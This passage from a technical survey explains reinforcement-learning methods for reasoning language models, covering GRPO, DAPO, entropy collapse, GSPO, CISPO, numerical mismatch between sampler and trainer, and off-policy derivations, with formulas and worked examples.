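Suppose a group has two answers, one of 1,000 tokens and one of 9,000. GRPO divides each answer's loss by its length, so each answer gets half the weight, and a token in the short one counts nine times as much as a token in the long one. DAPO divides the summed loss by the total of 10,000 tokens, so every token counts equally and the long answer gets 90% of the weight.

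Yu and colleagues at ByteDance made this change because very long answers often contained gibberish or repeated words. GRPO penalised each of those tokens too lightly, so answer length and entropy both grew in an unhealthy way. Weighting all tokens equally added only one point on AIME, but they report that it made training more stable.

DAPO's published formula divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so a token in a group of long answers still counts for less than one in a group of short answers. Dr. GRPO avoids this by dividing by a fixed constant.

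### The upper clipping limit

The entropy of a next-token distribution measures how uncertain the model is:

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log \pi(a).$$

The entropy of a policy's next-token distribution is zero when one token has all the probability. In the first GRPO runs at ByteDance, entropy dropped quickly and the answers in some groups became nearly identical. A policy in this state rarely samples different answers, so it is unlikely to find better ones.

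Yu and colleagues blamed part of the problem on PPO's symmetric clipping range. The range limits the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, so it restricts rare tokens far more than common ones. The table shows how high a token's probability can rise before the incentive to raise it ends, for three upper limits on the ratio.

| Old probability | Limit 1.2 (PPO) | Limit 1.28 (DAPO) | Limit 11 (DeepSeek-R1) |
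|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.0128 | 0.11 |
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.128 | no limit |
| 0.90 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

With the usual limit of 1.2, clipping can't limit the rise of a token with probability 0.9, because the probability would have to reach 1.08 first. It can go to 0.999 within one round, a gain of 0.099. A token with probability 0.01 can gain only 0.002 before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further. If the position has just two plausible tokens, moving from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.999 and 0.001 cuts its entropy from 0.33 to 0.008. In ByteDance's runs, the tokens that hit the upper limit had low probabilities, below 0.2 on average.

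DAPO raises the upper limit to 1.28 but leaves the lower one at 0.8, because a wider lower range would let the trainer push unlikely tokens down to almost nothing. The change is modest, since a token that reached the limit every round would still need 16 rounds to climb from a probability of 0.01 to 0.5, compared with 22 under the old limit. DeepSeek disclosed its own upper limit of 11 only later, which fits the DAPO team's suspicion that DeepSeek's early paper had omitted something important.

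*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests the two clipping limits separately on mathematics problems. Removing the upper limit raised entropy, and removing the lower one reduced it. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) offers a token-level explanation, that a higher upper limit lets through more of the updates that increase entropy. It also points out that raising the limit cannot work in strictly on-policy training, where clipping never acts.

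### Entropy spent and reward gained

Entropy also collapses without clipping, so the symmetric clipping range cannot be the main cause. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) saw entropy fall in an on-policy GRPO run that did not use PPO's clipped objective.

They also trained 11 base models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. On average, 73% of the loss of entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. By update 800 the figures were 94% and 93%. A simple curve fitted the relation between validation accuracy $R$ and entropy $H$:

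$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b.$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the data. When $H$ is well below 1, $e^H$ is close to $1 + H$, so the curve is nearly a straight line and $a$ is roughly the accuracy gained per unit of entropy lost. At zero entropy, accuracy reaches $b - a$, which Cui and colleagues interpret as a ceiling. They fitted the curve to the first 36 steps of runs with Qwen2.5 models and used it to predict the next 200, with a typical error of about one percentage point.

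GRPO, RLOO and a method with learned step rewards all followed the same curve on a seven-billion-parameter model. Changing how the trainer computes advantages, including whether it divides by the standard deviation, therefore did not change how much accuracy the model gained for a given loss of entropy.

The impressive fit is weak evidence that a model must use up entropy to improve. Accuracy and entropy both change fast at first and then level off, so plotting one against the other can give a smooth curve whatever causes the changes. The curve also describes only runs in which nobody intervenes to control entropy. In DAPO's own run, accuracy kept improving while entropy slowly rose. When Cui and colleagues deliberately raised entropy, they found no relation between its level and accuracy.

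### Why entropy falls

Their explanation for the fall is more convincing than the curve. A language model gives each possible token $a$ a score $z_a$, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. If an update changes the logits by small amounts $\Delta z_a$, the entropy changes by

$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_a \pi(a)\,\big(\log\pi(a) + H\big)\,\Delta z_a = -\operatorname{Cov}\big(\log \pi(a),\, \Delta z_a\big).$$

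The two expressions are equal because the average of $\log \pi(a)$ is $-H$. If the update raises each logit by $\eta$ times the token's advantage, entropy falls when likely tokens have high advantages and rises when unlikely tokens do. The formula for an ordinary policy gradient is more complicated but has the same general meaning.

Suppose two tokens are possible at some position, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and one always leads to a right answer while the other never does. If the likely token is the right one, the advantages are $+0.1$ for the likely token and $-0.9$ for the unlikely one, the covariance is about 0.2, and entropy falls by about $0.2\eta$. If the unlikely token is the right one, the advantages are $-0.1$ and $+0.9$, and entropy rises by the same amount.

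A pretrained model's more likely choices are usually its better ones, so the first case is more common. In the on-policy run, the covariance stayed positive throughout training and was highest on easy prompts. This supports the idea that GRPO loses variety faster when its data contain many easy problems.

The effect is concentrated in a few tokens. In the first step of a run with Qwen2.5-7B, the covariance averaged 0.003 over all tokens but 3.112 over the top 0.2%. Those few tokens therefore contributed about 0.006 (3.112 × 0.002) to the overall average, twice its actual value. Without them, the average would have been negative and the update would have tended to raise entropy.

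### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Cui and colleagues therefore proposed two methods that act on only a few tokens. For each token in a batch, the trainer subtracts the batch averages from the token's log-probability and advantage, then multiplies the two differences.

Clip-Cov randomly picks tokens whose product is high (between 1 and 5 in the experiments) and removes them from the update. This affected 2 tokens in 10,000. KL-Cov takes the tokens with the highest products and adds a penalty that keeps their probabilities close to the old ones. This affected 20 tokens in 10,000 for the smaller model and 2 for the larger.

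They compared these methods with GRPO and with DAPO's upper limit of 1.28. All the runs used eight updates per round and filtered out groups whose answers all received the same reward. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the average is over seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | 7B, AIME 2024 | 7B, average | 32B, AIME 2024 | 32B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.2 | 38.6 | 21.8 | 45.8 |
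| Raised upper limit | 18.1 | 38.8 | 35.6 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 22.1 | 40.4 | 32.3 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 22.6 | 40.6 | 36.8 | 52.2 |

The reported averages differ from the plain means of the seven scores by up to 1.3 points, but both new methods lead either way. The raised limit increased entropy and helped early on, but the run later became unstable and its accuracy declined.

The older remedy is to add an entropy bonus to the objective, which rewards the policy for staying uncertain. The bonus was hard to tune. Coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, 0.01 made entropy explode, and 0.005 kept entropy stable but did not improve accuracy.

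### Runs that still failed

Simple entropy controls had the same trouble in later runs. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes five versions of a small agent that answers questions by searching. Entropy in the first version fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, and learning stalled. The next two versions used an entropy bonus, which was either too weak to prevent collapse or strong enough to make the output incoherent. Raising the upper clipping limit alone delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. The fifth version added Clip-Cov and scored best. Verma worked with one or a few accelerators, so this is a case history rather than a controlled comparison.

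*Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) reports an attempt to raise entropy and then lower it by switching between fixed clipping limits. Entropy never followed that pattern and still collapsed.

Too much entropy can also ruin a run. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) describes a trainer that discards updates that change entropy by more than a set amount in either direction. The reward collapsed after about 700 gradient steps when the filter let through more of the updates that raise entropy, and after about 150 when it removed more of those that lower entropy. The same happened with other random seeds.

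Clip-Cov can fail too. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) reports a comparison in which a seven-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% on the MATH500 benchmark at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000. Its answers had grown until they hit the length limit, and almost none contained a final result in the required format. By then most groups contained only wrong answers, so they gave the policy no signal for recovery.

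In the same comparison, the method that drove entropy nearly to zero early in training still scored 71.0% on MATH500 with the seven-billion-parameter model. DAPO had the highest single-attempt score, 77.2%, but with 64 attempts KL-Cov scored 94.0% to DAPO's 92.6%. A sudden change in entropy is therefore a useful warning, but no particular level of entropy is a good target.

### How often a group is silent

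Entropy collapse also weakens the training signal from group baselines. If a policy gives nearly the same answer to a prompt every time, its groups for that prompt are usually all right or all wrong. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes a cycle in which low entropy leads to uniform rewards, which leave no gradient, and the policy stops improving. Models that had more supervised fine-tuning were more vulnerable. A model fine-tuned for one pass through the data lost 37% of its entropy during GRPO, while one fine-tuned for nearly six passes lost 78%.

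The chance of a silent group follows directly from the success rate $p$. If the $G$ answers are independent, all are right with probability $p^G$ and all are wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$. These events cannot happen together, so

$$P(\text{silent}) = p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

| Prompts | $G = 8$ | $G = 16$ | $G = 64$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p = 0.5$ | 0.8% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| $p = 0.25$ | 10% | 1% | practically 0 |
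| $p = 0.05$ or $0.95$ | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| Big-Math | 44% | 32% | 17% |

For the last row, Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Llama-3.1-8B's measured success rates on Big-Math. Drawing groups of eight directly from the recorded attempts gave 43%, so assuming independence introduces little error. These figures are for a fixed model; during training, the share of all-right groups grows as the policy learns to solve more prompts reliably, as Yu and colleagues observed.

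The model had solved 7.2% of the problems in all 64 attempts and 4.0% in none. Bay and Yearick count this 11.2% as providing no learning signal at any group size, which is slightly too pessimistic because a problem with a true success rate of 1% would produce 64 failures in a row about half the time.

### The price of full batches

If 44% of the groups have answers that are all right or all wrong, only about 287 of the 512 prompts in a batch affect the update, and the gradient is noisier than the batch size suggests. DAPO uses dynamic sampling to discard these groups and generate answers to new prompts until the batch holds 512 groups with both right and wrong answers. When the baseline is a plain group mean, this does not change the direction of the expected update, so the benefit is a larger effective batch.

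If a fraction $q$ of groups gives no gradient, dynamic sampling has to generate an average of $1/(1-q)$ groups for each one it keeps. That is 1.8 groups at $q = 0.44$, and 3.0 for prompts with a 5% success rate and groups of eight. In Bay and Yearick's simulated training, where more prompts came to have all their answers right as training went on, dynamic sampling generated 3.5 times as many groups as it used. It also improved the hardest prompts fastest.

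Yu and colleagues found that dynamic sampling hardly affected total training time, because generation often has to wait for the longest answers anyway and the model needed fewer steps to reach the same accuracy. Mao, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *RLVR without Ineffective Samples*, measured a much larger overhead. On Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target, DAPO generated 877,000 answers and GRPO 205,000. The table gives average test accuracy and running time, including for their own method, POPO. Their GRPO baseline already had the raised clipping limit.

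| Task and model size | GRPO | DAPO | POPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 3B | 51.6%, 2.8 h | 61.5%, 5.6 h | 60.4%, 3.2 h |
| Geometry with images, 3B | 44.9%, 6.8 h | 50.6%, 11.2 h | 50.0%, 6.8 h |
| Mathematics, 1.5B | 53.8%, 16 h | 55.1%, 30 h | 55.1%, 16 h |
| Mathematics, 7B | 61.7%, 31 h | 63.2%, 55 h | 63.3%, 34 h |

The two accounts are compatible, because Yu and colleagues looked at the time needed to reach a given accuracy, while the table gives the time for whole runs. On Countdown, the extra ten points are probably worth twice the time. On mathematics, the gain is only about 1.5 points for almost twice the time, and a developer might do as well by running GRPO for the extra hours.

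### Reusing answers and choosing prompts

POPO gets most of DAPO's benefit by filling the gaps in a batch with mixed groups from recent steps. It stores at most one batch of these groups and always uses the newest, because the policy has changed least since generating them. An importance ratio corrects for the change in the policy.

In further tests on Countdown, training collapsed when Mao and colleagues drew old groups at random from a store ten times as large, and also when they treated reused answers as if the current policy had written them. Dropping silent groups without replacing them worked only slightly better than GRPO, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from keeping the batch full.

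Another approach predicts which prompts will give mixed groups before generating any answers. MoPPS, one of the methods in the comparison, estimates each prompt's success rate from earlier attempts and favours prompts of middling difficulty. It scored 48.9% on the geometry task, four points above GRPO, with little extra time. The geometry dataset has only 3,000 problems, so each one comes up often enough for a useful estimate. On 40,000 mathematics problems, the gain was only 0.5 points for the smaller model and 0.2 for the larger. Favouring middling prompts can also exclude the hardest ones, from which the model may have the most to learn.

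Changing the reward can make groups with only right answers useful. *DSDR* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives each right answer a small bonus for differing from the others in the group, judged by its overall meaning and the formulas it uses. The rewards then differ even when every answer is right, and the policy learns to vary its correct answers.

### Prompts the model never solves

No method described here learns from a prompt that the model never solves. If every sampled answer gets a reward of 0, the group contains no success to reinforce. Dynamic sampling discards such a group, and POPO replaces it with a group from another prompt. Some replay methods insert an earlier right answer when all the new ones are wrong, which requires the model to have solved the prompt at least once. DSDR gives its bonus only to right answers, so an all-wrong group gets none. *Learning from Hard Prompts*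 (2026) amplifies the advantages of hard prompts, but it builds on dynamic sampling, which has already removed the all-wrong groups.

When every sampled answer to a prompt is wrong, a fixed baseline would still make those answers less likely, but it would give the policy no correct answer to learn from. Xiong and colleagues got better results by dropping all-wrong groups.

Larger groups help only when success is rare but possible. At a success rate of 1 in 10,000, about one in 625 groups of 16 contains a right answer. If the rate is exactly zero, the model can improve on that prompt only by learning from other prompts.

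## GSPO, CISPO and training on data the current model did not write

The policy gradient assumes that the training answers are sampled from the current policy. R1-Zero and DAPO made 16 updates from each round of answers, so most of their training was off-policy. GSPO and CISPO keep GRPO's group baseline but change how the trainer corrects for the difference between the policy that generated the answers and the current one.

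### Where off-policy data come from

Asynchronous training, like reusing a batch, produces off-policy data. Some accelerators generate answers while others update the policy, so the trainer doesn't have to wait for the longest answer in a batch. An answer may then be several updates old by the time the trainer uses it. PipelineRL, the system that trained the model in *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), sends new weights to the generating machines without pausing them. This keeps the data fresher, but one answer can contain tokens from several versions of the policy.

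Data can be off-policy even when the weights are identical. Developers generate answers with one program, the sampler, and compute gradients with another, the trainer. The two programs do the same sums in different orders. *RLAX* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on Apple's training system, explains that the order matters because computers round intermediate results. In the common 16-bit format BF16, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.003 to 1 twice gives 1, because each sum rounds back down, but adding the two 0.003s together first and then adding the result to 1 gives 1.0078. Over a whole network, such differences lead the sampler and the trainer to slightly different probabilities for the same token, so in practice the ratio between them is not exactly 1 before the first update, as it should be.

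### What an importance ratio can correct

An exact correction exists. Weighting each answer by its probability now divided by its probability then turns an average over the old policy's answers into an average over the current policy's:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[f(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y \mid x)}\, f(y)\right], \qquad \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y \mid x)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \rho_t.$$

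For long answers this weight is too noisy to use. Suppose the logarithms of the token ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.02, or about 2% per token. Over 10,000 tokens, the logarithm of the product has a standard deviation of $0.02 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 2$. If that logarithm is normally distributed, a few answers get most of the total weight, and 1,000 answers carry about as much information as $1{,}000 \times e^{-4} \approx 18$ unweighted ones.

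PPO and GRPO avoid the product by weighting each token by only its own ratio $\rho_t$. This corrects for the choice of that token, but not for how likely the current policy is to reach that point in the answer or how it would continue from there. The approximation is good when the policy has barely changed since the data were generated, and gets worse as the policy changes further.

### One ratio for the whole answer

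Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, blamed token ratios for the collapse of large models that Alibaba's Qwen team was training with GRPO. Going back to an earlier checkpoint and changing the clipping range often didn't rescue these runs. The researchers argued that the correction should apply to the whole answer because the reward does. They also argued that importance weights work only as an average over many samples, whereas GRPO samples only one token from each next-token distribution. The second argument is weak because GSPO also samples each answer only once, and both methods average across the batch. A better objection is that a token's own ratio leaves out the rest of the answer.

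GSPO uses the geometric mean of the token ratios:

$$s_i(\theta) = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/T_i} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \log \rho_{i,t}\right).$$

It puts this single number into PPO's clipped objective:

$$J_{\text{GSPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(s_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(s_i,\, 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\, 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\, A_i\big)\right].$$

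If a right answer has four tokens with ratios 1.5, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.1, GRPO's usual range of 0.8 to 1.2 drops the first token from the update and gives the others weights of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.1. GSPO instead takes the fourth root of the product of the four ratios, which is 1.32, and gets 1.07. It gives all four tokens that weight, or drops the whole answer if 1.07 is outside its range.

Averages over thousands of tokens lie much closer to 1 than single-token ratios do, so GSPO needs a far narrower clipping range. Zheng and colleagues used 0.9997 to 1.0004. For an answer of 10,000 tokens, this range lets the probability of the whole answer rise to about 55 times its old value or fall to a twentieth of it. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, the limits are only about 1.5 and 0.74 times the old value. A single token that doubles in probability can remove a right answer of 1,000 tokens from the update,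 since $2^{1/1000} \approx 1.0007$, but it would raise the average for a 10,000-token answer by only about 0.007%.

Inside this narrow range, $s_i$ never differs from 1 by more than 0.04%, so it has almost no effect as a weight. It is also not the correct weight, which would be the full product of the token ratios rather than the $T_i$-th root of that product. GSPO is better understood as a rule for deciding which answers are too stale to learn from. On the first update after sampling, when every ratio is 1, its gradient is the same as GRPO's, including the divisions by length and by the standard deviation.

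Zheng and colleagues compared GSPO with GRPO on a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, with four updates per batch. They tuned GRPO's clipping range to 0.8–1.27. With the same computation and number of prompts, GSPO had higher training rewards and did better on AIME 2024 and two programming benchmarks. They published only curves from one model, but they also used GSPO to train the Qwen3 models released in 2025.

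GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO, removing them from the update, and still learned faster. Zheng and colleagues took this as proof that GRPO's token-level gradients are noisy. The result at least shows that the number of clipped tokens is a poor measure of how much a method learns from its data.

### Experts that change between updates

The comparison used a mixture-of-experts model, for which token ratios are least reliable. In each layer of such a model, a router sends every token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Each expert is either used or skipped, so a tiny change in the router's scores can replace one expert with another and make a token's probability jump. Zheng and colleagues found that after each update, about 10% of the experts the 48-layer Qwen model activated for the same answer had changed. The token ratios then swung widely for reasons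 that had little to do with whether the answer was right. GSPO's average smooths out most of these swings.

Before GSPO, the Qwen team used "routing replay", which recorded the experts the old policy had used and sent the tokens to the same ones when computing the current policy's probabilities. Without it, GRPO failed to converge properly on the model. Routing replay requires extra memory and communication, and it may reduce the model's capacity because the policy can't use the experts its updated router would choose.

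*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a similar fix called Keep Routing. It takes the routes from the sampler, which also removes any routing differences between the two programs. DeepSeek calls this crucial for stable training and has used it since the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3.

The source of the routes matters more as the data get older. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025), also from the Qwen team, compares replaying the trainer's routes with replaying the sampler's. Each update used 1,024 answers, and the trainer made two, four or eight updates per batch. When the data were only slightly off-policy, the trainer's routes were enough and worked better than the sampler's. At eight updates per batch, training with the trainer's routes became unstable, and its best score before the collapse was slightly lower than with the sampler's routes. So a developer who replays the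 routes can train these models with token ratios instead of GSPO.

### Keeping the rare tokens

MiniMax had the opposite complaint about clipping. When it trained M1, a mixture-of-experts model with 456 billion parameters, it found that GRPO failed to produce long reasoning. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) traces the problem to the clipping of words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", which often mark where the model changes course. The base model gave these tokens low probabilities, so one update could push their ratios past the upper clipping limit. MiniMax made 16 updates per batch, and these tokens tended to contribute only to the first update. Raising the upper limit, as DAPO does, helped less than MiniMax had hoped.

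CISPO (clipped importance-sampling-weight policy optimization) keeps every token in the update and limits only its weight:

$$J_{\text{CISPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_i T_i}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \operatorname{sg}\big(\min(\rho_{i,t},\, c)\big)\, A_i \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})\right].$$

The "stop-gradient" operator $\operatorname{sg}$ makes the optimiser treat the weight as a constant. The general formula also has a lower limit, but MiniMax switched it off and tuned only the cap $c$. The table shows the multiplier on a token's gradient term $A_i\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ for GRPO with a range of 0.8 to 1.2 and for CISPO with an illustrative cap of 2.

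| Token ratio | GRPO, right answer | CISPO, right answer | GRPO, wrong answer | CISPO, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 2 |

If the probability of "Wait" in a right answer has risen from 0.01 to 0.015, GRPO stops reinforcing the token, while CISPO continues to reinforce it. CISPO also limits the last entry in the GRPO column for wrong answers, where a token that has become five times as likely gets five times the usual downward update. However, CISPO's gradient is slightly biased, and unlike PPO's formula, its formula does not stop the trainer from repeatedly raising the same token's probability.

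MiniMax compared CISPO with GRPO and DAPO by training Qwen2.5-32B with each method on DAPO's mathematics problems. CISPO matched DAPO's score on AIME 2024 in half as many steps, and scored higher than both after the same number of steps. It also used DAPO's dynamic sampling and a length penalty. The factor of two is rough because it comes from one comparison on one small benchmark.

M1's full reinforcement-learning run took three weeks on 512 accelerators, which cost about $535,000 to rent, though much of that efficiency came from a form of attention that reduces the computation needed to generate long answers. As MiniMax raised the maximum answer length from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens, the ends of answers turned into garbled text. Wrong answers were growing faster than right ones, so the late positions received mostly negative updates. MiniMax lowered the cap $c$, changed how it averaged the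 loss, and stopped generation whenever 3,000 tokens in a row each had a probability above 0.99, a sign that the model was repeating itself.

GSPO removes far more tokens than GRPO and CISPO removes none, yet both methods' developers report faster learning. This may be because neither method singles out rare tokens. GSPO drops whole answers based on an average over their tokens, and one unlikely "Wait" barely changes that average in an answer of 10,000 tokens.

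### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

MiniMax also found that M1's rewards wouldn't grow. The probabilities that the sampler and the trainer computed for the same tokens had a correlation of only about 0.9. The engineers traced the mismatch to the output layer and switched that layer to 32-bit numbers. The correlation rose to about 0.99, and the rewards began to grow.

GRPO's importance ratio doesn't detect this kind of error. The trainer usually recomputes the old policy's probabilities, so the ratio compares two versions of the policy inside the trainer and leaves out the probabilities the sampler used to choose the tokens. The resulting bias can reinforce itself. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, found that in every run that collapsed, the gap between the trainer's and the sampler's probabilities had grown beforehand. Some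 tokens ended up with a probability near 1 in one program and near 0 in the other, even though both used the same weights.

Truncated importance sampling adds the missing correction. It multiplies each token's term by

$$\min\left(\frac{\pi^{\text{trainer}}_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi^{\text{sampler}}_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},\ C\right).$$

If the trainer gives a token probability 0.30 and the sampler gave it 0.25, the weight is 0.30/0.25 = 1.2. If the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.05, the ratio is 10, and the trainer reduces the weight to the cap $C$. A stricter variant, masked importance sampling, uses the ratio for the whole answer and discards the answer if that ratio exceeds $C$.

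Qi and colleagues tested both on 1,460 problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved between 20% and 80% of the time at the start. The problem set is similar to the one in the BPCO experiments. Their version of GRPO left out the two divisions that Dr. GRPO removes. Where the table gives two figures, each comes from a different training program.

| Method | Number format | Best training accuracy (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | Outcome |
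|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | BF16 | 73 and 84 | – | collapsed |
| GRPO with truncated token weights | BF16 | 82 and 88 | – | collapsed |
| GRPO with masked answer weights ($C = 3$) | BF16 | 95 | 34 | stable but slow |
| Policy gradient with importance weights | FP16 | 99 | 39 | stable |

GSPO, which also ignores the sampler's probabilities, stayed stable longer in BF16 than GRPO with truncated importance weights and reached higher rewards. Both explicit corrections need an extra pass through the model, which adds about 25% to training compute.

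The fix in the last row of the table, switching from BF16 to FP16, needed no new algorithm. Both formats use 16 bits, but FP16 uses more of them for precision and fewer for range. Just above 1, its steps are about 0.001, eight times finer than BF16's. With BF16, the gap between sampler and trainer over a whole answer grew quickly with the answer's length. With FP16, the gap was about 24 times smaller. Using 32-bit numbers in the sampler also prevented collapse, but made generation nearly three times slower.

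The pattern held in runs with a 14-billion-parameter model, a mixture-of-experts model and a Llama-based model, the last of which became unstable in BF16 after about 150 steps. In FP16, the algorithms performed almost identically on the 1,460 problems, so some published differences between policy-gradient methods may reflect how well each one tolerates rounding errors. However, this test favours methods that remain stable over many passes through a small set of problems, and shorter runs on more data may be less affected.

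FP16's weakness is its narrow range. Its largest value is about 65,000, and very small gradients round to zero. To prevent that rounding, trainers multiply the loss by a large factor and divide the gradients by it afterwards. This scaling may not be enough for every model. MiniMax measured gradients in M1 from $10^{-18}$ to $10^{-5}$, a span of thirteen orders of magnitude, while FP16's normal range covers about nine.

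*LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) points out that changing the sampler to match the trainer slows generation and still leaves a gap between them in asynchronous training, because the sampler may be running older weights.

### Leaving out stale wrong answers

DeepSeek-V3.2 deals with old data and numerical mismatch in one step. Its trainer leaves answer $i$ out of the policy update if the answer has a negative advantage and

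$$\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})} > \delta.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the probability that the sampler reported, so the sum includes both the policy's changes since sampling and any disagreement between the programs. The left-hand side is $-\log s_i$, with $s_i$ computed from the sampler's probabilities. The rule therefore adds GSPO's lower clipping limit to GRPO's token-level clipping. Right answers stay in the update no matter how stale they are. DeepSeek says that the model learns most from its own mistakes, but that mistakes it would no longer make can mislead it. It reports that the mask stabilised some otherwise unstable training runs, but doesn't give figures or the value of $\delta$.

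DeepSeek also corrects a mismatch that developers create on purpose. Samplers often exclude the least likely tokens to keep nonsense out of the answers, then rescale the remaining probabilities. If the excluded tokens had a combined probability of 5%, every remaining token becomes about 5% more likely in the sampler than in the trainer. After 100 such positions, the trainer's probability for the whole answer divided by the sampler's is $0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$, even though the policy hasn't changed. DeepSeek's trainer applies the sampler's exclusions to the current policy, so the trainer and sampler compute probabilities over the same set of tokens.

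### A derivation that doesn't need fresh data

All these corrections treat off-policy data as a departure from what the theory requires. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) derives the same update without assuming that the current policy generated the answers.

They start from a modest goal, which is to raise the expected reward without moving far from the current policy $\pi_{\theta_t}$:

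$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \tau\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\theta_t}).$$

The solution multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{r/\tau}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Now define, for any answer $y_i$,

$$a_i(\theta) = r_i - \tau \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_t}(y_i \mid x)}.$$

At the solution, $a_i$ has the same value for every answer, because the rescaling factor depends only on the prompt. This holds for any set of answers, whoever wrote them. A trainer can therefore approach the solution by reducing the squared differences $(a_i - a_j)^2$ over all pairs in a group. At the starting point $\theta = \theta_t$ the logarithms are zero, and one gradient step gives

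$$-\nabla_\theta \sum_{i<j} (a_i - a_j)^2 = 2\tau G \sum_{i=1}^{G} (r_i - \bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x).$$

This is REINFORCE with the group mean as its baseline. When the answers come from an older policy, the group mean estimates that policy's success rate, which is a poor estimate of the current $p$. That doesn't matter in this derivation, because the mean comes from comparing pairs of answers.

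The result justifies the direction of one step toward a sensible target, but it doesn't guarantee that repeated steps lead to the best policy. Yao and colleagues give a counterexample with three actions worth 0, 0.8 and 1. An old policy chose them 30%, 60% and 10% of the time, so the mean reward was 0.58. The push on each action is its frequency times the difference between its reward and the mean, which gives $0.3 \times (-0.58) = -0.174$, $0.6 \times 0.22 = 0.132$ and $0.1 \times 0.42 = 0.042$. The second-best action gets the strongest upward push because it appears most often in the data, and the policy converges on it.

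That failure requires graded rewards. With rewards of 0 and 1, every right action scores above the mean and every wrong one below it, so in this simple setting the policy would settle on a right action. But another problem in the example also affects right-or-wrong rewards. The updates depend only on the fixed data and never shrink as the policy changes, so the policy's preferences keep growing until it always makes the same choice.

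Something has to limit how far the policy moves, and Yao and colleagues argue that this is the actual function of clipping in GRPO. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with stale data. With a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, GRPO performed almost identically to a version without the division by the standard deviation and a version that also omitted the importance weights. Plain REINFORCE without clipping collapsed. With no importance weights and a wider range of 0.4 to 3.0, the model learned faster and stayed stable, except in a stress test where all the data came from the initial policy. Results were similar for a Llama model on a tool-use task. These findings agree with Xiong and colleagues' result that importance ratios without clipping can do harm, and they make the very wide range DeepSeek used for R1 less surprising.

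Yao and colleagues predicted that GSPO's weights would also be unnecessary, and preliminary tests supported this. The weights are unlikely to matter because $s_i$ stays so close to 1.

Other restraints can replace clipping. Moonshot trains its Kimi models with a penalty on the squared logarithm of the importance ratio. A method from Meta subtracts slightly less than the group mean from each reward, which adds a small push toward imitating all the old answers. Yao and colleagues also got good results by dropping some of the wrong answers or giving high-reward ones more weight. Neither change gives an unbiased estimate of the policy gradient, but their derivation allows unequal weights on the pairs of answers.

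CISPO is harder to fit into this account, because it relies on importance weights and has no clipping in PPO's sense. The weights may limit the updates to some extent. As a token from a wrong answer becomes less likely, its weight falls toward zero and shrinks the update against it, whereas plain REINFORCE does not scale that update down.

### How much staleness is too much

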